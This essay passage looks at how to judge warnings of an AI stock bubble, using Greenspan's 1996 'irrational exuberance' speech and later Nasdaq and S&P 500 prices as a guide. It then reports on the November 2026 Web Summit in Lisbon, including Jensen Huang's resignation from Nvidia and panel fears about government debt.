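The best-known warning of the dot-com boom came more than three years before the crash. On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. The Nasdaq was then at about 1,300. It peaked at 5,049 in March 2000, almost four times as high, and fell to 1,114 in October 2002.

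An investor who sold Nasdaq shares on the day of the speech and never bought again was better off six years later than one who held on. For most of that time, though, selling looked like a mistake. Someone who bet against the index by borrowing and selling $100 of shares at 1,300 would have needed $388 to buy them back at the peak, and few lenders would have let the losses run that far. Burry could likewise be right about Nvidia's customers and still lose everything he paid for his put options, because they expire on a fixed date.

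Greenspan's record also depends on which index is used. The broader S&P 500 closed at 744 on the day he spoke. It did not close below that level in the crash that followed, or at all until February 2009, during a different crisis. By that measure, shares in general were not too expensive in 1996 but became so later.

Long waits are normal even for someone who judges the risk correctly. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a boom will end. The average wait is five years, and the chance of getting through the first three without a crash is 51% (0.8³). If prices rise by 15% a year for five years and then halve, they end up almost exactly where they began:

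1.15⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.006.

Someone who bought at the start would have gained nothing after five years, but for four of those years would have thought the sceptics were wrong. The year since the Lisbon interviews is equally consistent with this pattern and with there being no bubble, because prices rise before a crash and also rise when companies are earning more.

So it makes more sense to judge a warning by whether people who bought at the time went on to receive the earnings they had paid for than by the date of a crash. By that standard, those who thought the leading companies were too expensive in November 2025 look wrong so far. The companies may still prove too expensive at 2026 prices, but in that case the warning would have been more accurate a year later.

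### Web Summit, a year later

Web Summit returned to Lisbon in November 2026, a week after the Nasdaq's 5.5% fall and a week before Anthropic's listing. *Web Summit mostra que a era do entusiasmo pela IA acabou* (Alves, 2026), a Portuguese newspaper article, reports the view of SoftwareOne, which sells software and cloud services to businesses, that AI was no longer a promise and would have to be a business in 2027. SoftwareOne earns money by helping companies with that change, so it had reason to present the matter as urgent. But its complaint was close to one Kutylowski had made the year before, that companies wanted AI but had not yet worked out how to profit from it.

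News from Nvidia dominated the last day. On 12 November the company announced that Huang, its chief executive and co-founder, had resigned with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over until the board could find a successor. Nvidia's statement gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce* (2026) confirmed the resignation, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, linked it to a two-week scandal about his personal life and alleged spying.

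Huang's resignation is not evidence of a bubble, because it did not concern demand for chips. Five days later, Nvidia reported that its revenue had doubled in a year. The resignation could still affect Nvidia's share price if investors believed that the company's success depended on Huang. Two economists at the conference disagreed about how much his departure mattered. One called it "a critical mistake" and a "significant loss" for the industry, according to Euronews' *Nvidia without Huang 'a significant loss'* (2026), and the other thought that large corporations were built to outlast the people who run them.

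The risk of an AI bubble came up again that day, but a panel moderated by Euronews was more worried about government borrowing. Euronews' *Huang's exit, AI bubble and financial crisis fears in focus* (2026) reported the speakers' warning that public debt markets could set off the next financial crisis. If lenders demanded much higher interest from the American government, investors would probably demand higher returns on shares too, and the profits AI companies expect in the distant future would be worth less today even if their sales kept growing.
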